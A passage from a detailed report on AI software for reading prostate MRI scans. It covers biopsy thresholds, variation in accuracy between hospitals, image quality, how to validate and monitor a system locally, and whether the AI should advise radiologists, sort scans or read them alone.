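Men in screening feel well, and most have nothing to gain from a biopsy. A missed cancer also matters less, because the programme will invite the man again. In the second Gothenburg trial, according to Wallström and colleagues, men without a cancer diagnosis return after two to eight years, and those with a PSA above 1.2 return after two. Most cancers that one scan misses will still be treatable at the next. This does not hold for a fast-growing tumour, or for a man who ignores the second invitation because the first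 result reassured him.

### PI-RADS 3 or PI-RADS 4

The choice between PI-RADS 3 and 4 as the cutoff for biopsy involves the same trade-off. If radiologists are as accurate as the average reader in the PI-CAI study, then at a prevalence of 30 percent, the lower cutoff finds 15 more cancers per thousand men and causes 100 more unnecessary biopsies, or about seven per extra cancer found. At a prevalence of 4 percent, it finds two more cancers and causes 137 more unnecessary biopsies, or about 70 per extra cancer found.

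This supports using PI-RADS 4 as the screening cutoff. The German trial of 45-year-olds provides even stronger support, because a cutoff of 3 flagged most of the healthy men in it.

But the Stockholm data suggest the opposite. Abbadi and colleagues studied men there with a score of exactly 3. Biopsies found 62 significant cancers in these men and 107 were unnecessary, fewer than two for each cancer. The average radiologist's figures would imply about 14 unnecessary biopsies per cancer at Stockholm's prevalence. A score of 3 was evidently a much stronger sign of significant cancer in that trial, where experienced readers assessed men whom a blood test had already selected.

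The trials mostly follow this pattern. The Gothenburg, Finnish and Stockholm trials, which begin with a blood test, count a PI-RADS score of 3 as positive. Most studies that scan men without a prior blood test require a 4. So PI-RADS 4 is a sensible cutoff when MRI is the first test, but a doubtful one when only men with a worrying blood test result have a scan.

Doctors can also order another scan before deciding whether to do a biopsy. In VISIONING, a study of 229 men who had MRI as a first test, men with a score of 3 had a later scan with contrast, and had a biopsy only if the area still looked suspicious. A program that scores scans from 0 to 100 could allow the same approach with two thresholds, one for a biopsy and a lower one for another scan.

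### Reading the scan in two steps

A screening programme can also reduce false alarms by changing how radiologists read the scans. Thorley and colleagues tested a two-step method on the London scans, which they call "stage-gated" reporting. In the first step, three radiologists independently looked at only the T2-weighted and high b-value diffusion images. A radiologist called a scan positive only if the same spot looked abnormal on both. The scan moved to the second step if at least two radiologists called it positive, or if one did and the man's PSA was high for the size of his prostate.

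In the second step, one radiologist viewed the remaining images, including the ADC map, and gave a PI-RADS score. The threshold for recommending a biopsy was a score of 4 or 5, or a 3 with a high PSA density.

| London scans (385 men) | Original readings, PI-RADS 4 | Two-step reading |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies recommended | 42 | 17 |
| Significant cancers | 11 | 8 |
| Grade group 1 cancers | 5 | 1 |
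| Biopsies without cancer | 21 | 6 |
| No biopsy result | 5 | 2 |

Unnecessary biopsies fell from 26 to seven, a far larger reduction than the 19 percent reported for PI-CAI-2B. Thorley and colleagues describe the detection rates as similar, which understates the difference because three of 11 cancers went undetected, though with such small numbers this could be chance. They also left out 20 scans that were too poor to read with the two-step method, one of them from a man with significant cancer.

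The three lost cancers were in men with PSA levels of 1.0, 1.7 and 1.8. A programme that scans only men with a PSA of at least 3 would not have scanned any of them. The two-step method therefore loses fewer cancers when a blood test comes first, although such a programme would still miss those three.

A panel from six countries has since recommended this way of reading. In *Prostate Imaging Standards for Screening Magnetic Resonance Imaging (PRISM)*, Mayor, Light and colleagues (2026) first pooled six studies in which 1,426 men had MRI as a first test. For every 1,000 men scanned, radiologists recommended about 192 biopsies, which led to diagnoses of about 60 significant cancers and 14 of grade group 1. The panel's eight urologists, 11 radiologists and two pathologists then voted on 323 statements and agreed on 235.

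The panel did not endorse screening with MRI as such. Its advice applies if a country decides to use it:

- Programmes should offer MRI to men aged 50 to 70 with a life expectancy of more than ten years, and to Black men from the age of 45.
- A PSA test should come before the scan.
- The scan should use only T2-weighted and diffusion-weighted images and take no more than 15 minutes.
- Radiologists should see the full set of images only if the first two kinds show a suspicious spot in the same place.

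The experts could not agree on how high a man's PSA should be before he has an MRI scan. TRANSFORM, the British trial, is testing several options in its pilot. One group of men needs a PSA of at least 3 to be scanned, another needs at least 1, and a third is scanned regardless of PSA. The PSA requirement will affect the threshold for any AI system, because lowering it means scanning more healthy men, which leads to more needless biopsies for each cancer found.

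### A threshold for each hospital

Saha and colleagues recommend that each centre choose its own threshold based on what it uses the system for, how common and advanced cancer is among its patients, and how many staff, scanners and biopsy appointments it has. In the example above, the 17 percent group needs 219 biopsies per 1,000 scans. A hospital that can do only 150 has to raise the threshold or make men wait.

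Experience with another product supports the advice. *A pilot study of AI assisted reading of prostate MRI* tested an algorithm approved for sale in Europe on the scans of 57 Swedish men with a raised PSA. The algorithm flagged 29 men (51 percent), the local radiologists flagged 13, and a panel of experts flagged eight, all using the same nominal cutoff of 4. Some of the additional men may have had cancer, but a programme that planned its biopsy clinics around the experts' rate would have needed more than three times the planned capacity to biopsy everyone the algorithm flagged.

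Radiologists' cutoffs do not carry over reliably either. PROSA, an Italian trial of MRI as a first test, counted a score of 3 as positive and found 12 percent of its scans suspicious, while the London trial required a 4 and found 11 percent. In the first step of the two-step study, three radiologists read the same scans using the same written criteria, and one called 14 scans positive while another called 72.

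The advice is hard to follow because a hospital needs data on many cancers to choose a threshold well. Suppose it tests a threshold on 30 men with significant cancer and the system detects the cancer in three quarters of them. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 290 cancers. A clinic where 30 percent of the men have significant cancer would see that many in fewer than 1,000 scans, but a programme where 4 percent do would need more than 7,000. The programme would also need biopsies or long follow-up to find the cancers that both the system and the radiologists had missed.

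The proportion of men flagged is much easier to measure than the number of cancers missed. A thousand scans are enough to estimate it to within two or three percentage points, without any biopsies. Within a few months, a hospital can therefore set a threshold that matches its biopsy capacity, but it may still have only a vague idea of how many cancers it is missing.

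## Checking the system at a new hospital

Even a carefully chosen threshold is of little use if the system ranks a hospital's patients badly. PI-CAI-2B ranked them much better at some hospitals than at others. Yesil reports how its AUC varied across 25 sites:

| AUC | Share of sites | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 32% | 8 |
| From 0.80 to just under 0.90 | 40% | 10 |
| Below 0.80 | 28% | 7 |

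The system puts one pair of men in ten in the wrong order at an AUC of 0.90, and one pair in five at an AUC of 0.80.

### Which hospitals these were

Neither Yesil nor the press release on ZorgKrant.nl specifies which scans the 25 AUCs come from. They most likely come from the 2,000 internal test scans, because Saha and colleagues planned separate AUCs for each centre or city only for those scans. The scans came from 26 cities, and one city may have had too few cancers to calculate an AUC, which would leave 25. The three outside groups came from only 20 cities. PRIME's 18 cities averaged 26 men each, about eight of them with significant cancer, so an AUC for a single city would mean very little. But a city can have several hospitals, so some of the 25 sites may have come from the outside groups.

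If the sites were internal, PI-CAI-2B had trained on scans of other patients from nearly all of them. The weak results would then have come mostly from hospitals whose scanners and patient populations were already represented in the training data, and the system might do worse at a hospital that supplied no scans. PRIME offers some reassurance, because none of its cities supplied training scans and its AUC of 0.86 is in the middle band. But that AUC is an average over 18 cities and could hide weak results in several of them.

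In the protocol, the team predicted that the AI's performance at some centres might remain limited because of the mix of patients or the quality of the images, even after training on scans from those centres.

### How much of the spread is chance

An AUC measured on a small number of men can be a long way from the true value. The usual way to estimate the error is a formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, which also produced the approximate intervals given earlier for the three outside groups:

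SE² = [A(1 − A) + (c − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (c × h)

SE is the standard error, A is the true AUC, c is the number of men with significant cancer and h is the number without it. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates how often two men with significant cancer would both score higher than the same man without it. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates how often one man with significant cancer would score higher than two men without it.

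At a site with 40 scans, 12 of them from men with significant cancer, and a true AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. The standard error is therefore 0.075, and the 95 percent interval is about ±0.15. The hospital could measure an AUC of 0.72 or 0.97 through ordinary sampling variation. With 200 scans, 60 of them from men with significant cancer, the interval narrows to about ±0.065.

The small site has 336 pairs to compare (12 × 28), and each of the 12 men with cancer appears in 28 of them. If one of these men has a tumour that hardly shows on MRI, his scan alone can make the system get a twelfth of the comparisons wrong.

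The newer collection's 1,000 internal test scans came from 22 cities, an average of 45 per city, so most of the 25 sites were probably about as small as the one in the example. If the system's true AUC were 0.85 at every site, chance alone would put about a quarter of the small sites below 0.80 and another quarter at 0.90 or above. The reported shares are 28 and 32 percent.

So a large part of the spread may be noise. The reported split corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.095 around an average of 0.855, and chance would contribute 0.075 if every site had 40 scans. Variances add up, which leaves

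√(0.095² − 0.075²) ≈ 0.06

for real differences between hospitals. On that estimate, about one hospital in six has a true AUC below 0.80, instead of more than one in four. The estimate is shaky, because 25 small sites would also be compatible with no real differences at all. If the sites were much larger than the protocol suggests, on the other hand, nearly all of the spread would be real. With 200 scans each, chance would push only one or two of the 25 below 0.80.

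A hospital should therefore be slow to reject or endorse the system after a small test. If true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.06, a hospital that measures 0.70 on 40 scans most likely has a true AUC near 0.80.

### Good and bad images

Yesil calls image quality "the decisive factor" and reports that the AUC fell from 0.88 on optimal scans to 0.78 on degraded ones. This means that, given one positive and one negative case, the system would rank them in the wrong order 22 percent of the time on degraded scans, compared with 12 percent on optimal ones.

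For this comparison, Saha and colleagues planned to use the second version of PI-QUAL (Prostate Imaging Quality), which rates the technical quality of a prostate scan as 1 (inadequate), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (optimal). Movement during the scan can blur the T2-weighted images, and gas in the rectum can distort the diffusion images of the adjacent part of the prostate, where many tumours grow.

The protocol calls for a PI-QUAL analysis of image quality in the outside groups and a comparison between centres using the internal scans. Yesil links the two analyses, but they probably involve different patients. Neither he nor the press release reports that the seven weak sites had the worst images.

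Image quality is also unlikely to explain all seven weak results, because its effect is too small. If a site's AUC is roughly a weighted average of 0.88 for its optimal scans and 0.78 for its degraded ones, about 80 percent of its scans would have to be degraded to bring it below 0.80. It's hard to believe that more than a quarter of the hospitals had images that bad. Small samples and differences between patients must account for some of the weak results.

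The 0.78 is uncertain. If a tenth of the men in the outside groups had degraded scans, and cancer was as common among them as in the groups overall, the figure would be based on about 35 cancers and have a margin of error of nearly 0.10.

A study at a single hospital gives better evidence that image quality matters, because differences between scanners and patients play a smaller part. AuntMinnie's *AI framework could improve MRI quality control in prostate cancer* describes the study, which Tiago Coelho and colleagues at Radboud published in August 2026. They trained a network on 1,229 sets of T2-weighted images to give each scan a quality score, then compared that score with diagnostic performance on 568 other examinations. As they raised the minimum score, the AUC of a cancer-detection system rose from 0.92 to 0.99, and the accuracy of the hospital's radiologists rose from 77 to 85 percent.

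The figures rose because the researchers left out the poorer scans. The network did not improve any images, though AuntMinnie presents the rise as an improvement in cancer detection. The patients whose scans were left out would still need a diagnosis, perhaps from a repeat scan.

Poor image quality makes scans harder for radiologists to read too, so a system with an AUC of 0.78 may still be as good as radiologists reading the same scans. A hospital can find out only by comparing both on its own scans. If both do badly, fixing the scanning protocol will probably help more than buying different software.

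### Expertise and patients

Henkjan Huisman, the Radboud professor who led the study, says in ZorgKrant.nl that the role AI can play in a hospital depends on image quality, the hospital's expertise and the characteristics of its patients.

A hospital's expertise matters even though the software reads scans by itself, because staff set up the scanner, position the patient and provide the diagnosis against which researchers judge the system's results. Suppose PI-CAI-2B gives a man a high score because of a real tumour, but the urologist's biopsy needle misses it. The hospital records no significant cancer, and the system's correct result counts as a false alarm. The same system will therefore seem less accurate at a hospital with less accurate biopsies.

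The mix of patients also affects the AUC, as the many easy comparisons in the Stockholm group suggest. If family doctors refer only puzzling cases to a hospital, it will measure a lower AUC, even if the system reads any given scan as well there as elsewhere.

### What happened to other systems

Tests of three other systems show how these factors play out. The PAIR-1 study, published as *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, is the British one in which Pi had an AUC of 0.91 and the original radiologists 0.95. Each of the six hospitals supplied 42 scans, and Pi's results differed from one to another:

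| Site | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 (0.95–1.00) | 100% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.99 (0.96–1.00) | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.83 (0.67–0.97) | 82% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) | 93% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.91 (0.78–0.99) | 93% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.89 (0.74–0.98) | 100% | 23% |

The table is only weak evidence that Pi ranks patients better at one hospital than at another. The AUCs at the best and worst sites differ by 0.16, but if the true AUC were 0.91 everywhere, the best and worst of six samples this small would typically differ by about 0.15.

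The 95 percent interval for specificity at site 6 runs from 9 to 37 percent, far below the overall figure of 67 percent. The published rates imply that Pi flagged about 35 of the 42 men there, only about 11 of whom had significant cancer. Its AUC at the site was still a respectable 0.89, so Pi ranked the men in roughly the right order, but it gave nearly all of them scores above the threshold that had worked elsewhere. The researchers recommend a site-specific threshold for sites 3 and 6. That could help a lot at site 6, but at site 3 it would only trade missed cancers against false alarms.

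PAIR-1 was also an easier test than daily practice. The researchers excluded poor-quality scans, scans from machines other than each hospital's preferred one, and men whose MRI report and biopsy did not match. Five of the hospitals had supplied earlier scans for training. Only site 4 was completely new to Pi. The team chose it because it had the most ethnically diverse patients and a scanner model that was not in the training data. Pi's AUC of 0.92 there is encouraging, but it is based on 42 men.

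The second test, of an open-source model, had weaker results. Hall (2025) reports in *MRI-Based Deep Learning Model Bolsters Prediction of PI-RADS 3 and 4 Lesions* that Patricia Johnson and colleagues at New York University ran the model on scans of 151 men. Its AUC was 0.91 for predicting a PI-RADS score of 4 or more and 0.86 for a score of 3 or more, but only 0.78 for significant cancer.

The gap shows why radiologists' reports are a poor substitute for biopsy results. A model can learn to flag what radiologists find suspicious, including harmless inflammation, and a hospital that tested it against its own reports would get an AUC near 0.9. In practice, the model had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 53 percent. Three radiologists with two to five years' experience had sensitivities of 57 to 84 percent and specificities of 67 to 87 percent. The model found more cancers than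 the radiologists, which is the headline result, mostly because its threshold was looser.

The third test is the study of 600 men mentioned earlier, in which Emily Knott of Stanford University and colleagues ran Siemens software and found an overall AUC of 0.813. Hall gives separate AUCs according to why the men had been scanned:

| Group | Men | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier biopsy | 358 | 0.832 |
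| Earlier biopsy without cancer | 119 | 0.822 |
| Active surveillance | 123 | 0.707 |

Among the men on active surveillance, the software's specificity was only 32 percent at a cutoff of PI-RADS 3. Many of these men have a visible low-grade tumour, so the software has to distinguish between grades of cancer rather than between cancer and normal tissue. One man in five in this study was under surveillance. If a hospital with a similar mix calculated a single AUC for all its patients, the result would be too low for most of them and much too high for those under surveillance.

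Pi's higher AUC, 0.91 against 0.813 for the Siemens software, does not show that Pi is better. All 600 men in Knott's study went on to have a biopsy, but 46 percent of the men in PAIR-1 did not, and their clean-looking scans will have raised Pi's AUC.

### Collecting the scans

A hospital that wants to test a system on its own patients should start with consecutive scans, meaning the scans of every eligible man over a set period. If staff pick the cases, they will tend to remember striking tumours more readily than blurred images and ambiguous spots.

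The hospital should also count the scans the system cannot use, because radiologists will have to read those without its help. Saha and colleagues excluded men whose images were missing or mismatched, or showed only part of the prostate, so the published AUCs don't cover them. The hospital should analyze the results for men on active surveillance separately.

The number of cancers limits the precision far more than the number of scans. For a true AUC of 0.85, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives these margins:

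| Scans | Men with significant cancer | 95% margin for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 (30%) | ±0.15 |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | ±0.065 |
| 340 | 102 (30%) | ±0.05 |
| 200 | 8 (4%) | ±0.17 |
| 1,500 | 60 (4%) | ±0.06 |

Testing the system on 200 scans from a screening programme is therefore less informative than testing it on 40 from a hospital clinic. A small hospital will struggle to collect enough cancer cases of its own and might do better to pool its scans with nearby hospitals that use the same scanner and protocol.

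Old scans are convenient for this, but they can't show whether the software works with the hospital's computers. Nearly all the published evidence has this limitation. The 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence models vs radiologists in the detection of clinically significant prostate cancer* found only retrospective studies to include. *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer* describes a test on new patients at St. Olav's hospital in Trondheim. The researchers first ran their software for three weeks with 13 patients to check that it was properly integrated and to refine the protocol. They then enrolled consecutive patients until October 2024.

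PI-CAI-2B is not yet available for routine care, so a local test would be a research project. UroToday reports that hospitals can already try the PI-CAI algorithm through the Grand Challenge platform.

### Finding out who had cancer

The hospital then needs a diagnosis for every man, including those who went home after a clean scan. In *Requirements for AI development and reporting for MRI prostate cancer detection*, the PI-RADS steering committee counts a scan as a true negative only after at least two years of follow-up. The requirements are meant for developers and cover only men who have not had a biopsy before, but the same rule makes sense for a hospital.

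Huisman and several other members of the SCARLET-1 team helped write the requirements, but the study does not meet this one for most of the men who had no biopsy. A hospital can do better by checking its own records and a cancer registry, if its country has one.

However, the scans must then be at least two years old, and the hospital may have replaced its scanner since. A reasonable compromise is to use older scans to calculate the AUC and a batch of recent ones to check that image quality and the range of scores are still similar.

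If follow-up is impossible, the hospital could assume, as SCARLET-1 did, that about 3 percent of the unbiopsied men have a hidden cancer. In a clinic, these cancers make little difference to the results. Suppose 60 of 200 men have a confirmed cancer and another 60 have had no biopsy, about two of whom would have a hidden cancer. If the system ranked those two no better than chance, a measured AUC of 0.85 would fall to 0.84. The small sample is a much bigger problem, although in screening the missing diagnoses can matter as much.

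### AUC, calibration and threshold

Once the hospital has the scores and diagnoses, it can calculate the system's AUC and compare it with that of its own radiologists on the same scans. The steering committee expects a system to do at least as well as radiologists on both the AUC and a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged men who have cancer against the sensitivity. In a screening programme, the precision-recall curve shows when a system raises many false alarms, which the AUC would not.

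The next check is calibration, or whether the scores match real probabilities. The hospital groups the men by score and counts the cancers in each group. If 50 men have scores around 20, about ten should have significant cancer. If only four do, the scores are probably too high for this hospital. The SCARLET-1 protocol doesn't include this analysis, so a hospital has no published figures to compare with its own.

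Scores that are accurate in one setting will usually be wrong in another where cancer is less common. Suppose a score of 60 really means a 60 percent chance of cancer in a clinic where 30 percent of the men have it. The man's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, compared with average odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. His scan has therefore multiplied his odds by 3.5. In a screening programme where 4 percent of the men have cancer, the average odds are 4 to 96, or 0.042, and the same scan raises them to

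3.5 × 0.042 ≈ 0.146,

which is a probability of about 13 percent. A doctor who told this man that he had a 60 percent chance of cancer would frighten him badly and for no good reason. The hospital can correct the scores with a simple formula fitted to its own data, without affecting the AUC.

After that, the hospital can set a threshold by weighing missed cancers against biopsies, as described in the previous section. It should then test the threshold on a separate set of scans.

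### Watching for changes

Huisman says in ZorgKrant.nl that a single test is not enough ("Een eenmalige test is niet genoeg"). He wants hospitals to keep monitoring a system's performance as patients, scanners and image quality change. Saha and colleagues, quoted by Hall, warn that a changing mix of patients can affect performance "in ways that are not immediately apparent". They are particularly concerned about systems that regulators cleared based on good results in a narrow setting.

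Tracking the AUC is a slow way to detect a problem. Suppose a new scanner produces such poor images that the true AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.78. If a clinic compares 200 scans from before the change with 200 from after it, and 60 men in each batch have cancer, the difference will reach statistical significance only about half the time. The clinic would also have to wait for the biopsies and follow-up before it could make the comparison.

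A hospital can see at once what share of men the system flags. If it scans 100 men a month and the system normally flags 30 percent of them, chance will move the monthly share by up to about nine percentage points either way, and the quarterly share by about five. A lasting rise to 40 percent would stand out within three months. The hospital would not know at first whether more men had cancer or the system was raising more false alarms, but biopsy results would begin to show which within weeks. A fall is more worrying, because men whom the system stops flagging may never have a biopsy.

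Some changes call for a new check straight away, such as a different scanner, a new scanning protocol, a software update or a lower PSA limit for referral. After a software update, the hospital can run the system again on a stored set of scans and see whether the scores have changed. To check the system on a new scanner, it needs scans taken on that scanner.

Image quality may be the most useful thing to monitor, because staff can measure it on the day of the scan, while there is still time to repeat the scan. Coelho's network could do this automatically if it works at other hospitals. It handles only T2-weighted images so far, and the researchers want to add diffusion-weighted ones. Until they do, a fault that affects only the diffusion-weighted images could go unnoticed unless someone looks at them.

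## Using the system alongside radiologists

A hospital can check locally how well PI-CAI-2B ranks its patients, but their care also depends on who sees the scores and who can overrule them. SCARLET-1 did not test this. The system read old scans by itself, no radiologist saw its output, and the output did not affect any patient's care.

A hospital could use such a system in three ways:

| Use | Who makes the final decision on the scan | Error that becomes more likely |
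|---|---|---|
| Advice | The radiologist | The radiologist follows bad advice or ignores good advice |
| Sorting | The system for clear cases, the radiologist for the rest | The system clears a man with cancer, and no radiologist sees his scan |
| Reading alone | The system | The same mistake affects many men before anyone notices |

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which tests and treatments to use. All seven commercial products in its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026) work in the first way.

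### Advising the radiologist

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested PI-CAI-1, the predecessor of PI-CAI-2B, as an aid to radiologists. They recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. The readers had a median of five years' experience with prostate MRI, and 18 were still in training. The researchers counted as experts the 34 who reported having read more than 1,000 cases in total and more than 200 a year.

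Each reader assessed 60 scans twice, four weeks apart. Readers saw the AI's output in the first round for half of the scans and in the second round for the other half, so that remembering a scan would not favour reading with or without the AI. The AI provided a map of suspicious spots, laid over the T2-weighted image, and a score from 1 to 10 for the whole case. The team had set the scale on 420 other scans so that each score covered about a tenth of the men. A score of 10 therefore meant that a man was in roughly the most suspicious tenth, not that he almost certainly had cancer.

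The study used 360 scans, 122 of them from men with significant cancer.

| | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity at PI-RADS 3 | 94.3% | 96.8% | – |
| Specificity at PI-RADS 3 | 46.7% | 50.1% | – |

Sensitivity and specificity rose together, so the readers did more than move their cutoff. The gain was small. Among 1,000 men, 300 of them with significant cancer, readers would find seven or eight more of those cancers, and there would be about 24 fewer unnecessary biopsies. The average number of grade group 1 cancers that readers flagged stayed at 35, so the advice did not reduce overdiagnosis.

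Less experienced readers gained more:

| Gain with AI | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Sensitivity | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Specificity | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |

Non-experts with the AI had a higher AUC than experts without it, but they still wrongly flagged more men. Twilt and colleagues suggest that non-experts tend to follow the AI's recommendations but keep their own false positives because they don't want to miss a cancer. That seems plausible, since dismissing a spot that already looked suspicious takes more confidence than checking one the AI points out.

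The readers changed their PI-RADS score in a third of the 3,660 pairs of readings. They switched from negative to positive in 278 pairs and from positive to negative in 330, so the decision about a biopsy might have been different in roughly one pair in six. Some of these switches probably had nothing to do with the AI, because radiologists who reread a scan after a month do not always agree with themselves, and the study had no group that read the scans twice without help. The switches helped on balance, since the share of men with significant cancer among those whom readers cleared fell from 6 to 3 percent.

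The AI alone did better than the readers who had its advice. With that advice, the readers closed only about half of the gap between their unassisted AUC and the AI's, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. Longer training with the scores might help. A bolder conclusion would be that radiologists should leave some decisions to the system.

However, the test scans favored the AI because they came from the PI-CAI study, and three of the four hospitals had supplied its training data. In PRIME, where none of the hospitals had supplied training data, PI-CAI-2B's AUC was 0.86. An AI at that level might be no better than the radiologists using it. It could still help if it made different mistakes from theirs, but a hospital should not count on the gain that Twilt's team measured.

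The study also does not show that AI advice improves on good hospital practice. By the study's averages, the readers with AI flagged about 237 of the 360 men, 119 of whom had no significant cancer. The hospitals' own radiologists had given a score of 3 or more to 189 men. Even if they had missed ten cancers, at most 77 of those 189 men would have had no significant cancer. As in the PI-CAI study, the comparison favours the hospital radiologists because their scores had influenced who had a biopsy, but the gap between them and the readers with AI is much larger than the effect of the AI.

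### Extra targets for the needle

AI advice can also lead to more needle samples, as a small study of real patients shows. In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues (2025) connected a different, publicly available AI to the image system at the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist first read each scan without help, then looked at the areas the AI had marked and decided which should be biopsied.

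In 35 men, the radiologist accepted 23 targets that only the AI had proposed. Twelve were benign, seven were grade group 1 cancers and four were significant cancers. In three of the four men with significant cancer, it was also found in another target. The AI therefore changed one man's diagnosis, but its targets also led to about 46 extra needle samples and seven more findings of low-grade cancer. The yield was similar for the 21 targets that only the radiologist had marked, four of which were significant cancers.

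In an earlier phase with 58 patients, the AI marked suspicious areas in 21 of the 27 scans that the radiologist considered clear. An expert can reject most such marks, but a less confident reader might refer more of them for biopsy. The software returned a result within a minute in 57 of the 58 cases, and the one failure was on a scan that lacked a high b-value image.

### A second opinion on PI-RADS 3

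AI advice should be most useful when radiologists are unsure. In October 2026, DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American imaging company RadNet, announced a study of this, which appeared in *European Radiology*. According to Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026), the researchers used scans of 787 men from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, taken from 2014 to 2025. Combining the radiologist's assessment with DeepHealth's software could have reduced biopsies by 18.9 percent, with a sensitivity of 98.4 percent.

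Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026) summarises an interview about these findings with the radiologist Francesco Giganti. The software can reclassify a spot scored 3 as harmless, which means the man can avoid a biopsy, or as suspicious, which strengthens the case for one.

Of the 787 men, 380 had significant cancer, so at a sensitivity of 98.4 percent, about six of them would have gone without a biopsy. The number of men who would have benefited is less clear, because Imaging Technology News reports a reduction in biopsies, while Diagnostic Imaging reports a reduction in unnecessary biopsies, which are fewer. If every man would otherwise have had a biopsy, about 143 men without significant cancer would have avoided one under the first reading, and about 77 under the second. That is between 13 and 24 biopsies avoided for each missed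 cancer.

Most clinics would find that tradeoff attractive. But the result comes from past scans, the company sells the software, and nearly half of the men had significant cancer, compared with about 30 percent in PRIME. The meaning of a score of 3 also varies between hospitals. In the Stockholm trial, more than a third of the men with that score had significant cancer, so lowering their scores would be riskier there than in a hospital where radiologists give a 3 to anything slightly unusual.

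### Deciding the clear cases

If radiologists overrule good advice, one option is to let the system decide the cases in which it is very confident and send only the others to radiologists. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, simulated this with readings from the PI-CAI study.

The method uses two thresholds: the system clears men who score below the lower one and flags men who score above the upper one, and a radiologist reads every scan in between. The researchers set the thresholds on 100 scans and tested them on the 400 that the 62 radiologists had read. For scans between the thresholds, they used the radiologists' existing verdicts.

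The AI's result was final in 195 of the 400 cases. Specificity rose from 57.7 percent with radiologists alone to 69.2 percent with sorting, while sensitivity barely changed (89.4 and 89.0 percent). False alarms therefore fell from about 113 to 82.

On its own 195 cases, the AI had a sensitivity and a specificity of 94.7 percent. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that about 75 of these men had significant cancer. The rest then follows approximately from the published percentages:

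| Rough estimates | The AI's 195 cases | The other 205 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Men with significant cancer | 75 | 58 |
| Cancers found by the AI | 71 | – |
| Cancers found by the average radiologist | 71 | 47 |
| Men without significant cancer | 120 | 147 |
| False alarms by the AI | 6 | – |
| False alarms by the average radiologist | 37 | 76 |

On the cases it decided, the AI found about as many cancers as the average radiologist and raised far fewer false alarms. The radiologists wrongly flagged nearly a third of the men without significant cancer in these cases, so scans clear enough for the AI to decide were apparently not clear to them.

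The other half of the scans was harder. The radiologists missed almost one in five of the cancers and wrongly flagged about half of the men without one. In a department that sorted its scans, radiologists would read only these harder cases, whereas the simulation used verdicts from radiologists reading an ordinary mix. A radiologist who knows that the AI was unsure about every scan might flag more of them, which would reduce the gain.

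On the full set of PI-CAI test scans, the hospitals' own radiologists found more of the cancers than the simulated sorting workflow did (96 percent against 89), with about the same specificity. Sorting would probably help more in departments where radiologists read alone than in those where they routinely discuss difficult cases.

The most serious error is for the system to clear a man who has cancer, because no radiologist will see his scan. By the estimates above, about four of the 118 men whom the AI cleared, or 3 percent, had significant cancer, compared with about 8 percent of all the men whom radiologists cleared when they read every scan. The AI's all-clear was therefore fairly reliable in these hospitals. A false alarm is less dangerous, since a doctor has to look at the scan anyway to plan the biopsy. In their reading study, Twilt and colleagues suggest that doctors should review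 the cases that the AI flags before deciding on a biopsy.

The lower threshold is hard to set. If a third of the 100 scans used to set it came from men with cancer, a limit that misses about 5 percent of cancers depended on only one or two men. A threshold that works at one hospital may also fail at another, as Pi's did at one of its six British sites. The software flagged nearly everyone there, so the hospital would only have lost its savings. If scores were too low instead, the system would clear men with cancer while showing a large reduction in workload.

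The possible savings are largest in screening. If the AI did as well in a programme where 4 percent of the men have significant cancer, it would clear about 410 of every 1,000 men, and only about one of those 410 would have significant cancer. This estimate is optimistic, because the AUC in SCARLET-1's London group was 0.84, while PI-CAI-1 had reached 0.91 on the 400 scans in the simulation.

A cautious hospital could use the software only to decide which scans radiologists read first. British hospitals usually read prostate scans in the order they are taken, according to NICE, so a man with an obvious tumour may wait behind healthy men. NICE lists faster review of suspicious scans among the possible uses of the products it assessed. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the worst result of a low score is a longer wait. This saves no reading time, but it could speed up the diagnoses that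 matter most. In England, only 29 percent of urological cancers diagnosed after a referral between October 2021 and June 2024 were diagnosed within 28 days.

### Reading alone

SCARLET-1 comes closest to testing the third use, in which no radiologist reviews the system's result. The best argument for this use comes from Twilt's reading study, in which the AI alone had a higher AUC than radiologists using it. In a hospital without a prostate radiologist, the alternative to relying on the AI may be a long wait or a reading by someone with little experience.

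The outside results don't support this use yet. At the threshold Hall reports for the screening groups, PI-CAI-2B missed about a quarter of the known significant cancers, and a lower threshold would lead to many more biopsies.

Radiologists also check the scan for problems other than prostate cancer. The 2023 version of the algorithm crops out most of the pelvis before it searches for tumours, so it would not detect a swollen lymph node or a tumour in the bladder. If PI-CAI-2B works the same way, someone still has to look at the rest of the scan. Some scans are also unsuitable for software. NICE lists metal hip replacements, earlier prostate treatment and a biopsy in the previous eight to 12 weeks among the contraindications for one commercial product, ProstatID. A hospital that relied on such a product would still need a radiologist to read these men's scans.

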